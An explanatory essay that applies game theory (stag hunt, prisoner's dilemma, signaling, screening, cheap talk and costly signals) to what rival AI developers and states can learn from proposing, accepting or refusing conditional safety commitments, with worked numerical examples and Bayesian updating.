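# Proposing safety commitments to competitors as a way to reveal their intentions

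## What a proposed commitment is and what it can reveal

A safety commitment is a promise by a company or state not to do something dangerous that it could otherwise do, such as testing a weapon or releasing an AI system that no outsider has examined. Companies and states often offer their rivals a conditional commitment, which binds only if the rivals make and keep the same promise. A rival can accept, refuse or stay silent, and the side that made the offer will usually take the response as evidence of what the rival wants. The rival can also try to infer why the other side made the offer. Economists and political scientists study such inferences with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

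Take two invented AI developers, Pell and Rusk. Pell writes to Rusk and offers to delay its next model until an outside laboratory has finished testing it, provided that Rusk does the same. Rusk says no. Pell is the proposer here and Rusk the responder, and the refusal could mean any of these things:

- Rusk wants to race. It would push ahead even if it knew that Pell was holding back.
- Rusk doubts that Pell would comply. Pell's letter offers no way to find out whether Pell has quietly given the model to a few large customers.
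- Rusk fears for its secrets, since outside testers would handle its unreleased model.
- Rusk's lawyers worry that two competitors who agree on release dates are breaking competition law.
- The terms are bad. If Rusk's model is ready and Pell's needs four more months of work, the delay costs Rusk a good deal and Pell nothing.

Of the five reasons Rusk might have for refusing, only the wish to race would make it a racing rival. A refusal for any of the other four is an innocent refusal, which could come from a cautious rival, meaning one that would keep a safety commitment if the others did too. Asking Rusk for its reasons is of limited help, because a racing rival can cite secrecy or competition law as easily as a cautious one.

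### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In game theory, Pell and Rusk are players. Each has payoffs, numbers that rank the possible outcomes by that player's preferences. Rusk's type is what Rusk privately is or wants, here cautious or racing. Pell cannot see Rusk's type and has only a belief about it, meaning a probability for each type. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by being the only one to change.

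How much Pell should care about Rusk's intentions depends on the game they are in. In *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2007), the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes two games whose payoffs differ in one number. Both appear below with his numbers and the developers' choices. Each entry is the payoff to the developer choosing the row, and the other developer faces the same payoffs.

**Stag hunt**

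| | Rival holds back | Rival pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Push ahead | 2 | 2 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Push ahead | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer earns one point more by pushing ahead, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also pushes ahead. Both developers therefore push ahead and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Learning more about Rusk's intentions doesn't change Pell's best choice.

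The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau, retold in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). Hunters who all stay at their posts can catch a deer, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each player's best reply is to match the rival's choice to hold back or push ahead, so the game has two equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose Pell thinks Rusk will hold back with probability p. Holding back then earns Pell 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average, while pushing ahead always earns 2, so Pell does better by holding back whenever p is above one half. A proposal that reveals Rusk's intentions is useful because the evidence can move p across one half and change Pell's best choice.

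The threshold for p depends on the payoffs. In his 2001 version, Skyrms gives 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting alone at one's post, so p has to exceed three quarters. A cautious Rusk that thinks Pell has a 60 percent chance of keeping its word would accept under the first set of payoffs and refuse under the second.

The tables differ only in the payoff for pushing ahead while the other side holds back, which is 2 for a cautious rival and 4 for a racing rival. Outsiders cannot see this payoff. Even two cautious developers can end up racing, though, because Pell needs to know both Rusk's type and what Rusk believes about Pell.

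In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) compared the two games as they apply to states and asked why anyone would abandon a hunt that could give them their own first choice. They might misunderstand the situation or fear that another member of the group is unreliable. Voicing that fear makes matters worse, because the others then expect a defection and become more likely to defect themselves. If Rusk answers "we don't trust you", it may be honest and still push Pell towards racing. Jervis also pointed out that a vulnerable hunter, who will starve without food today, may chase the rabbit even though he likes venison and trusts his companions. Similarly, if a developer is about to run out of money, its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do with a year's cash in the bank. Even a correct reading of intentions can become outdated, because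 leaders change and a government that sincerely wants restraint cannot bind its successors to want it.

A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when it is repeated. Suppose that Pell and Rusk play one with a 60 percent chance of another round each time. Each chooses between always pushing ahead and "tit for tat", which starts by holding back and then copies the rival's last move. By Skyrms's calculation, two tit-for-tat players get 7.5 each, and two players who always push ahead get 5 each. If the strategies meet, the player who always pushes ahead gets 7 and the tit-for-tat player gets 4. These totals make the choice of strategy a stag hunt, in which tit for tat is the better choice if the chance that the rival also plays it is above two thirds. With these payoffs, the stag hunt disappears if the chance of another round drops below one half. So a rival's intentions can matter in a prisoner's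 dilemma too, as long as the players expect to keep meeting. A developer that thinks the next model will settle the contest for good doesn't have this reason to care about them.

Writers on AI disagree about which game the developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the argument for racing towards human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it on the grounds that racing adds to the dangers, that winning may be worth less than advocates of racing suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with recasting the contest between states as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Pell's offer fits both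 categories, because outside testing is a safe practice and delay is a concession in a race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. When the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike, and a wider gap never makes it less likely. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At middling risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and at high risk, restraint is the only equilibrium. Both firms in the model know the risk and each other's profits, so neither has private information to reveal. Real executives disagree about the risk. If Rusk's managers rate it low and Pell's rate it middling, Rusk sees a prisoner's dilemma where Pell sees a stag hunt. If Rusk then refuses a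 proposed commitment, Pell may learn more about Rusk's estimate of the danger than about its ambition.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other firm responds. Pell's offer has this weakness because it delays release without limiting training. If Rusk is racing, it could sign the offer and keep training.

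### Commitment, signaling and screening

The modern theory of commitment starts with the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. His claim that he will not go higher is now true, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

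Schelling described a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. He counted the "right" to be sued among a company's useful privileges, because nobody would lend to or contract with a firm that could walk away. Pell's letter is a weak commitment by that standard. Pell could strengthen it by depositing money that it loses if it releases early. Others would also need a way to check that Pell is keeping the commitment. Schelling noted that nobody can measure whether a country is promoting exports "as much as possible", so bargainers may have to settle for something they can observe. Others can observe whether a test report is finished, but not whether a company is "developing responsibly".

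The same essay contains an early form of the idea of using a proposal as a probe. Schelling's list of features that matter in a negotiation includes whether there is any penalty for hiring an agent to make insincere offers just to test the other side's position. He also saw the risk that an opening offer may reveal how eager the proposer is. One remedy was to start small. Two donors who each promise the Red Cross a million dollars if the other pays may both be tempted to cheat, but if they pay in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money. Pell might likewise begin with a two-week delay to a minor model.

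In signaling, an informed player acts first and others infer its type from the action. The economist Michael Spence worked out when this inference succeeds in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can see a worker's education but not their productivity. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and a given amount of education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. Education doesn't raise anyone's output, but it can still show employers who is more productive, because only the more productive workers find it worth the effort.

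Spence's numbers carry over to AI developers. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 1 to either type of developer, and each month of voluntary delay loses a racing developer 1 and a cautious developer one half. If observers take a delay of at least a month and a half as a sign of caution, the cautious developer delays, losing 0.75 to gain 1, while the racing developer does not, because it would lose 1.5. The types then separate, meaning that they act differently and so reveal which type they are. If observers require only half a month, both types delay, and if they require three months, neither does. In both cases the types pool, meaning that they act alike and reveal nothing. Any requirement between one month and two separates them. Spence defined an equilibrium in such a market as a set of beliefs that experience then confirms. Trust in a half-month delay does not meet this definition,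 because observers would eventually learn that racing developers delay that long too.

A costly signal, then, is an action whose cost would deter some types from copying it. A cost that falls equally on both types does not distinguish them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a different test in its work on AI, which is that backing down must harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially. It distinguishes four forms of signal. Pell could tie its hands with a public pledge, sink money into a testing facility, accept inspections whose costs recur for years, or invest in more interpretable models and recoup some of the expense later. Any of these would expose a racing developer only if it met Spence's condition.

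Cheap talk, by contrast, consists of statements that bind nobody and require the speaker to give up nothing. Pell's bare assurance that it cares about safety is an example. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk can be uninformative even between players who would both gain from cooperating.

Screening reverses the order of moves. An uninformed player sets terms so that different types respond differently. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied insurers who cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. An insurer can offer full cover at a high price alongside partial cover at a low price. Risky customers choose full cover and safe customers accept the partial policy, so that each customer discloses the risk by choosing. (Older papers can confuse here: the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information*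 (2001) points out that Stiglitz himself, in 1975, used "screening" for what economists now call signaling.)

In Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance model, safe customers go without full cover so that insurers can distinguish them from risky customers, who gain nothing from the safe customers' loss. Similarly, if the terms in Pell's letter are strict enough to deter a racing Rusk, they will also burden a cautious Rusk, perhaps enough to cause a refusal. Rothschild and Stiglitz also observed that what a customer's choice reveals depends on all the other policies on sale. If a regulator has already offered Rusk a milder testing agreement, Rusk's refusal of Pell's version is weak evidence that Rusk wants to race.

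### One proposal, several audiences

Pell's letter is a signal because Pell knows its own type and moves first. It is also a screen because Pell sets the terms without knowing Rusk's type. How far Rusk's answer should shift Pell's belief about Rusk's type depends on how often each type of rival would give that answer.

The two purposes can conflict. If Pell insists on inspectors based inside both companies, Rusk will probably refuse if it is racing, but it may also refuse if it is cautious, because it may suspect Pell of seeking its secrets. If Pell asks only for a joint statement of concern, Rusk will sign whether it is racing or cautious. Pell's own position also affects how its offer should be interpreted. A developer that has fallen behind gains from a general delay even if it plans to race later, so its offer is weaker evidence of caution than the same offer from the leader.

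Pell might also publish its letter for a third audience of voters, regulators, investors or its own staff, and might even hope that Rusk refuses in front of them. Publicity is also useful because it lets a company stake its reputation on a promise. Schelling thought this was a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but it works only if others can see both the offer and the outcome. However, publicity also increases what Rusk loses in reputation, access or legal standing by refusing. Under enough pressure, Rusk will accept in public even if it intends to race, and Pell will learn less than it would have from a private refusal.

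Actual proposals address several of these audiences at once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support. They also record that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back the tools that such a slowdown would need, and that critics warned that government intervention could protect the incumbents' profits. The executives who voiced support may have been addressing Amodei, the US government, or both, and a developer that intended to keep racing could have said the same thing while giving up little.

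## What a proposal reveals about the side that makes it

Before Rusk answers Pell's letter, it will want to know why Pell wrote it. Pell might be cautious, or it might be racing and hoping to slow Rusk down. What Rusk can infer depends mostly on what Pell gave up by making the offer. Rusk may also learn something Pell didn't mean to disclose, such as how far its research has progressed.

### Offers that cost nothing

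The best-known argument against trusting a free offer comes from Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*. His game has these payoffs for the player choosing the row, and the other player faces the same ones:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| Defect | 8 | 7 |

This is a stag hunt, since each player does best by matching the other. But defecting is much safer. It yields at least 7, so cooperating is better only if the rival is more than seven-eighths likely to cooperate.

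Suppose Pell says "let us both cooperate" before the two sides choose. Pell wants Rusk to cooperate whether it plans to cooperate or defect itself, because Rusk's cooperation raises Pell's payoff from 0 to 9 if Pell cooperates and from 7 to 8 if Pell defects. Pell would make the same proposal in either case, so Rusk learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

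The argument depends on a defector earning one point more when the other side cooperates. In Skyrms's 2007 version of the stag hunt, pushing ahead pays 2 whatever the rival does, so a player who means to push ahead has no reason to lie about it. AI developers are closer to Aumann's case, because a developer that is racing would much prefer its rival to wait.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Farrell and Rabin explain when to believe a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true. In their example, Sally knows her own ability and a firm called Rayco has to choose a job for her. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will describe her ability truthfully and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job is better paid and she wants it whatever her ability, Rayco can't rely on what she says. Farrell and Rabin call a speaker "self-signaling" if she wants the listener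 to believe a statement only when it is true, which is not the case for Aumann's player.

Farrell and Rabin nevertheless suspected that talking would lead players in Aumann's game to cooperate. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this disagreement in the laboratory. Farrell and Rabin thought that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, and that people lie less than game theory predicts. When a speaker is tempted to exaggerate only a little, vague statements can be credible even though precise ones can't. Rusk might reasonably believe Pell when it says its new model is worrying, but ignore its estimate that the risk of disaster is exactly 12 percent.

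Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, went further and found conditions under which free talk can prevent an arms race between fully self-interested players. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. Each government's inclination to arm is private and lies on a continuous scale. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side arm but would arm if they expected the other to, while a few would arm regardless. Whether or not it buys weapons itself, every government wants the other side to stay unarmed, so Aumann's objection applies in full.

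When governments don't talk to each other, fear spreads among them. Suppose 1 percent of governments always arm, and another 3 percent arm if they see a 1 percent chance of facing an armed rival. That chance is now 4 percent, which is enough to frighten the next group into arming, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström show that if governments' inclinations to arm vary in the right way, this process continues until all of them arm, even if very few would have armed regardless.

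Now let each government send a friendly or a hostile message first. Baliga and Sjöström explain the result with three types:

- A very tough government always arms.
- A fairly tough government wants to do whatever the other side does.
- A normal government arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will.

A friendly message makes the other side least likely to arm, but it leaves the sender unsure what the other side will do. A hostile message removes that doubt but makes the other side more likely to arm. The very tough government will arm anyway, so it has no use for certainty and sends the friendly message. The normal government also sends the friendly message because it has little to gain from certainty. The fairly tough government loses most from guessing wrong, so it sends the hostile message, accepting a greater risk of facing weapons in exchange for knowing what the other side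 will do. If the governments that always arm are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero.

Suppose that 2 percent of governments are very tough, 18 percent fairly tough and 80 percent normal. A friendly message rules out the fairly tough governments, so the chance that the sender is very tough rises slightly, from 2 in 100 to 2 in 82. The message is still useful, because a normal government can accept that remaining risk. In this model, friendly messages help cautious rivals find each other but don't expose a rival that is racing.

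Baliga and Sjöström's result also depends on racing rivals being rare. They note that talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides are known to prefer arming. If Rusk thinks there is a one in three chance that Pell is racing, it can take little comfort from their result. Their historical examples also illustrate this. They describe Britain's attempt to avert a naval race with Germany in 1912 as sincere, meaning that Britain intended to arm only if Germany seemed hostile. In 1935 Germany accepted a limit of 35 percent of the British fleet, but Hitler had no intention of respecting it.

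### Offers that cost something

A proposer can add a cost to its words. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of doing so in 1997. A side that sinks costs spends something at once and cannot recover it. A side that ties its hands pays nothing now, but arranges to suffer later if it goes back on its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two differ in two respects, the date of the payment and whether it depends on later behaviour. Combining the two distinctions gives the four kinds of cost that CSET applies to AI. For Pell they might look like this:

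| Kind of cost | When Pell pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Pell builds a testing laboratory for everyone's use |
| Installment | Later | None | Pell agrees to fund outside inspectors every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Pell avoids the cost | Pell signs a contract with a penalty for early release |
| Reducible | Now | Pell recovers the cost | Pell deposits money and gets it back after the delay |

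Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
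| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost added nothing to credibility unless X could recover it by keeping its word. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, since a determined sender would have accepted a higher cost. Comparisons between the four kinds of signal are less reliable, because their ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45 even at zero cost, when all four describe the same threat. That gap comes from wording alone, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost for sunk, installment and tied-hands signals. The participants were also judging threats, not promises like Pell's.

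Political scientists call trying to prove peaceful intentions reassurance. Andrew Kydd did much of the early formal work on it. In his 1997 model, "greedy" states want war and "security seekers" want peace, and their early decisions about arming can show which type they are. His 2000 model covers gestures whose risks only a trustworthy side would accept.

Such a gesture works like education in Spence's model. Suppose Pell can delay its model before Rusk has agreed to anything, and Rusk's trust is worth 3 to Pell. Pell loses 1 by acting first if it is cautious, because it minds the delay only a little, but loses 5 if it is racing, because it wants speed most.

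| | Value of being believed | Cost of acting first | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious proposer | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Racing proposer | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Pell delays first only if it is cautious, so Rusk can trust Pell if it does. If Rusk's trust were worth more than 5 to a racing Pell, it would delay too, and the delay would no longer show Rusk which kind of proposer Pell is.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. If Pell's investors would abandon it over a delay, acting first might lower even a cautious Pell's payoff by 4, and it would stay silent. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this problem is common. A government that means to carry out a threat loses nothing by staking its reputation on it, but one that wants to prove it is peaceful usually has to give up something it needs, such as forces that also protect it against third parties.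 Pell has the same difficulty if a third developer is close behind. When honest proposers can risk only weak gestures, dishonest ones can easily copy them.

Yoder adds that an arms control agreement is good evidence of peaceful aims only if its terms favour the other side, because an aggressive state would also sign an agreement that improved its own position. By the same reasoning, an offer to delay is better evidence of caution when it comes from the competitor that is ahead.

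The intentions of a proposer that expects to grow stronger are also harder to infer. Yoder's example is China, which cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s. Even if its aims were hostile, China would have had good reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to act on them, so American observers could infer little from its behaviour. Similarly, a small AI developer that depends on the goodwill of larger ones may propose restraint now and lose interest in it once it leads. Rusk also may not know which of Pell's concerns led to the offer, since a developer can drop a product because it is dangerous or because few customers want it.

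Proposers and responders may disagree about what counts as a cost. CSET warns that companies may assess the costs of a signal differently from governments. Its example of a reducible cost is investing in more interpretable AI models. That investment would be a poor test of Pell's caution because a racing developer could also recover the expense, since engineers who understand how a model works can improve it faster. If Pell forfeits a deposit by releasing early, it gets no such benefit from the money.

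### When the prize is decisive

In the example above, trust was worth the same to both types of proposer. It may well be worth more to a proposer that is racing, which can exploit the other side's trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which the United States seems likely to develop AI that would give it a "decisive strategic advantage". A state with such an advantage could get its way in every domain and hold that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible. But a rival that fears the United States will gain one might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would benefit from showing that it would not use its AI to threaten other countries' survival.

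Their game has three steps:

1. The United States, which knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, chooses how large a signal of restraint to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side the same amount.
3. If there is no war, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive government profits from doing so and a restrained one doesn't. The rival loses more than it would have lost in a war.

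Suppose war costs 2 and an aggressive government's profit is 10. If the signal is a sunk cost, it would have to exceed 12 to make an aggressive government give up and accept war, since paying 12 for a prize of 10 leaves it no better off than fighting. But a restrained government would never pay 12 to avoid a war that costs 2. An aggressive government would therefore bear any sunk cost that a restrained one would, and it has more to gain. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

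With tied hands, by contrast, even an aggressive government has no reason to exploit its advantage if the United States would lose at least 10 by doing so. Both types then send the signal and hold back, so the rival is safe with either type but still doesn't know which it faces. That should satisfy a rival that cares more about safety than about knowing the government's intentions. Patell and Guest find that tied hands can separate the types only if they also assume that an aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Reducible costs give the same results.

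A penalty as large as 10 is hard to find. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The usual penalty for a broken promise is damage to reputation, and they give two reasons to think it would be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need anything from them. The evidence on voters is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, while Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei in which punishment by voters did make assurances credible.

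A restrained government can become an aggressive one, because officials leave and the prospect of great power changes those who stay. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If the rival would lose 20 to an aggressive United States and 2 in a war, it will stay at peace only as long as it thinks the chance of such a change is 10 percent or less. This calculation assumes that only good intentions restrain the government. By the logic of Patell and Guest's game, a penalty larger than the prize would also restrain a government whose intentions had changed, so such a change does the most harm when the commitment relied on intentions.

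Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals are meant to make the penalty large enough. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This wouldn't depend on voters or reputation, but nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a government with overwhelming power might take them back. If rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse one, a modest signal may be enough to keep them from attacking.

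Something similar applies to companies. If Pell believes that its next model will settle the contest, it may not care much about angering customers and regulators by breaking a pledge. So before Rusk decides how much to rely on Pell's pledge, it should find out how decisive Pell thinks a lead would be.

States may not accept such a binding commitment. Fearon advised leaders to prefer tying hands to sinking costs when they could. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that in practice they do the reverse, because they want to be free to stay out of the wrong war. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a member decline to fight, and he finds no clear violation of any of them once that language is taken into account. Because members could decline to fight without breaking the treaties, their compliance is weak evidence that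 the treaties were binding.

If Reiter is right, states prefer sunk-cost signals, which cannot reveal restraint in Patell and Guest's game. But his argument is about commitments to go to war, and he doesn't extend it to every kind of promise. He expects leaders to bind themselves more readily when they value credibility more than flexibility. A promise of restraint carries a different danger, that the proposer will be bound by it while its rival cheats. A conditional commitment reduces that danger by releasing the proposer if the rival defects.

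Reiter's findings also help in interpreting a proposal's exit terms. If nearly every state insists on an exit, then finding one in a proposal is little reason to suspect the side that wrote it. A proposal with no exit for its proposer, or only a narrow one that others can check, is unusual, and Rusk should give it more weight.

### Offers that give away progress

Even a sincere offer can make a rival speed up. When Pell offers to delay its next model, Rusk may conclude that the model is nearly ready. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a closely related problem, in which a laboratory finds that its AI has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish the evidence. Publishing helps outsiders protect themselves, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, but it also gives a competitor reason to think the laboratory is ahead, since advanced projects produce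 dangerous findings more often.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced. The competitor can keep to its planned pace or accelerate. Accelerating adds 10 to its payoff if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. In either case, accelerating also reduces its payoff by 3, plus another 3 for added risk once the danger is confirmed. The competitor will therefore accelerate only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. If every laboratory published its evidence, the chance would be 70 percent and the competitor would always accelerate.

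The laboratories foresee this. Being chased costs an advanced laboratory 3 and a less advanced one 1, so the advanced ones keep quiet more often. Their silence lowers the advanced share among those that do publish, until the competitor is indifferent and accelerates only some of the time. Ding then varies how much a laboratory gains by publishing:

| | Gain of 4 | Gain of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish | 18% | 33% |
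| Other laboratories that publish | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a publishing laboratory is advanced | 60% | 61% |
| Chance that the competitor accelerates after a warning | 61% | 100% |

The percentages in the first two rows refer to laboratories that have found evidence. Raising the reward leads to more warnings and more racing but barely changes the competitor's estimate of the sender's progress. With a gain of 7, accidents are more likely than if nobody could publish. In the model, warnings that earn no outside reward reduce the risk of accidents, because a laboratory that shares the danger would not prompt its competitor to try to catch up unless the warning made an accident less likely.

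How far this happens in practice is uncertain. Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but the programme dated from February. Ding accepts that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that developers respond to news of progress in general. For example, OpenAI said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

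Pell's letter offers Rusk an alternative to accelerating, which a warning does not. But unlike a warning, a letter without evidence doesn't establish the danger, and in Ding's example the competitor hesitates because the danger is confirmed. If Rusk saw no danger, it would accelerate on a 30 percent chance that Pell was ahead. A proposer that wants restraint therefore has reason to attach its evidence of danger, as long as the evidence doesn't reveal how the model works or how capable it is.

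In the model, a leader may also have an innocent reason for making no proposal. While rivals think they can still catch up, an advanced developer has the most to lose if they find out where it stands, so it may stay silent even if it is cautious. Under those conditions, Rusk should not treat a leader's silence as a sign of racing, and should expect many proposals to come from developers that are behind. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage rivals instead.

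Governments run the same risk. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States revised its military rules on autonomous weapons to signal restraint, rivals might conclude that it had discovered something new and speed up their own work.

Ding finds that a confidential channel to outside defenders greatly reduces the problem. When the gain from publishing is 4 and the gain from reporting in confidence is slightly less, the competitor accelerates after 8 percent of public warnings, down from 61 percent. Pell can't copy this exactly, because a proposal has to reach the rival, but it could send the technical evidence to an outside laboratory instead of including it in the letter. Pell could also make its offer on a fixed date each year, or before training begins, so that Rusk could infer nothing from the timing. An early offer would also be better evidence of caution, because Pell would not yet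 know which side the delay would hurt. The offer would need a penalty for withdrawal, because otherwise Pell could cancel it if it found itself ahead.

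## What accepting or refusing reveals about the rival

Rusk has read Pell's letter and now has to answer. If it signs, it gains from the restraint that both sides show, and it avoids the refusal cost, meaning whatever it would lose by saying no. In return it has to bear the cost of complying. Rusk will therefore sign if

*gain from mutual restraint + refusal cost > cost of complying*

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a cautious Rusk and 1 to a racing Rusk, and a refusal would cost either of them 2. A cautious Rusk then signs any terms that cost it less than 6, while a racing Rusk signs only if they cost it less than 3. Terms that cost between 3 and 6 separate the types:

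| Cost of complying | Cautious Rusk | Racing Rusk | What Pell learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signs | Signs | Nothing |
| 4 | Signs | Refuses | Rusk's type |
| 7 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

The separating range depends on the refusal cost. It would run from 1 to 4 with no refusal cost, and from 6 to 9 with a refusal cost of 5. Suppose Pell's terms cost 4 and Pell publishes its letter, which raises Rusk's refusal cost to 5. A racing Rusk would then sign too, since 1 + 5 is more than 4, so a signature would no longer reveal whether Rusk is racing. Pell could restore the separation by tightening its terms until they cost more than 6, but only if it knew how much the publicity had raised the refusal cost. If that cost might be either 2 or 5, no terms would separate the types in both cases, because the range for 2 ends at 6, where the range for 5 begins.

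Undetected cheating has the same effect as shaming. If a racing Rusk could sign terms that impose a loss of 4 and avoid half of that loss by training in secret, it would lose only 2, which is less than 3, so it would sign. Verification helps Pell learn Rusk's type because it makes a racing Rusk bear the full loss.

The loss from complying includes everything the terms impose. Suppose the terms would otherwise mean a loss of 4 for a cautious Rusk, but outside testers would also put its secrets at risk, which Rusk counts as a loss of 3. Its total loss is then 7, and it refuses. States have long given secrecy as a reason for refusing arms inspectors. Pell does better with terms that hurt a racing rival more than a cautious one. For example, a cap on very large training runs might mean a loss of 1 for a cautious Rusk, because it had few such runs planned, and 5 for a racing Rusk. Those terms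 separate the types whenever the loss from refusing is below 4, so Pell wouldn't need to know that loss precisely.

### Updating on the answer

In practice Pell can't observe any of these numbers. Some cautious rivals have secrets that make the terms too expensive, and some racing rivals depend so heavily on public goodwill that they sign. An answer is therefore evidence about Rusk's type, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose Pell starts with a 40 percent estimate that Rusk is racing, and thinks that 80 percent of racing rivals and 30 percent of cautious ones would refuse. Out of 100 such rivals:

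| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 racing rivals | 32 | 8 |
| 60 cautious rivals | 18 | 42 |
| Share that are racing | 64% | 16% |

A refusal raises Pell's estimate from 40 to 64 percent, and an acceptance lowers it to 16 percent.

Now suppose the terms are worse, and 70 percent of cautious rivals would refuse, while racing rivals behave as before. There are then 42 cautious refusals alongside the 32 racing ones, so a refusal raises Pell's estimate that the rival is racing only to about 43 percent. A refusal is much weaker evidence than before because cautious rivals now refuse almost as often as racing ones. An acceptance is also weaker evidence, since it lowers the estimate only to 31 percent.

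This can make the exchange useless. With the payoffs in Skyrms's 2001 stag hunt, Pell should hold back only if it is more than three-quarters sure that Rusk will. If a cautious Rusk that signs will keep its word, Pell holds back after an acceptance under the better terms, because the acceptance makes it 84 percent sure that Rusk is cautious. Under the worse terms, an acceptance makes Pell only 69 percent sure, so it pushes ahead whatever Rusk answers.

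In both cases, the estimates after the two answers average back to 40 percent when weighted by how likely each answer is. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) uses this property to work out what a player's actions can make others believe. Pell can also use it to check its own reasoning. If Pell would take a refusal as proof of racing but dismiss an acceptance as empty talk, it has made a mistake, because one answer can be evidence of racing only if the other is evidence of caution.

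The two shifts can differ greatly in size. Suppose public pressure is so strong that only 20 percent of racing rivals and 2 percent of cautious ones refuse. An acceptance then lowers Pell's estimate only from 40 to 35 percent, but a refusal raises it to 87 percent. When pressure makes nearly every rival sign, Pell learns little from most answers but a lot from the rare refusal.

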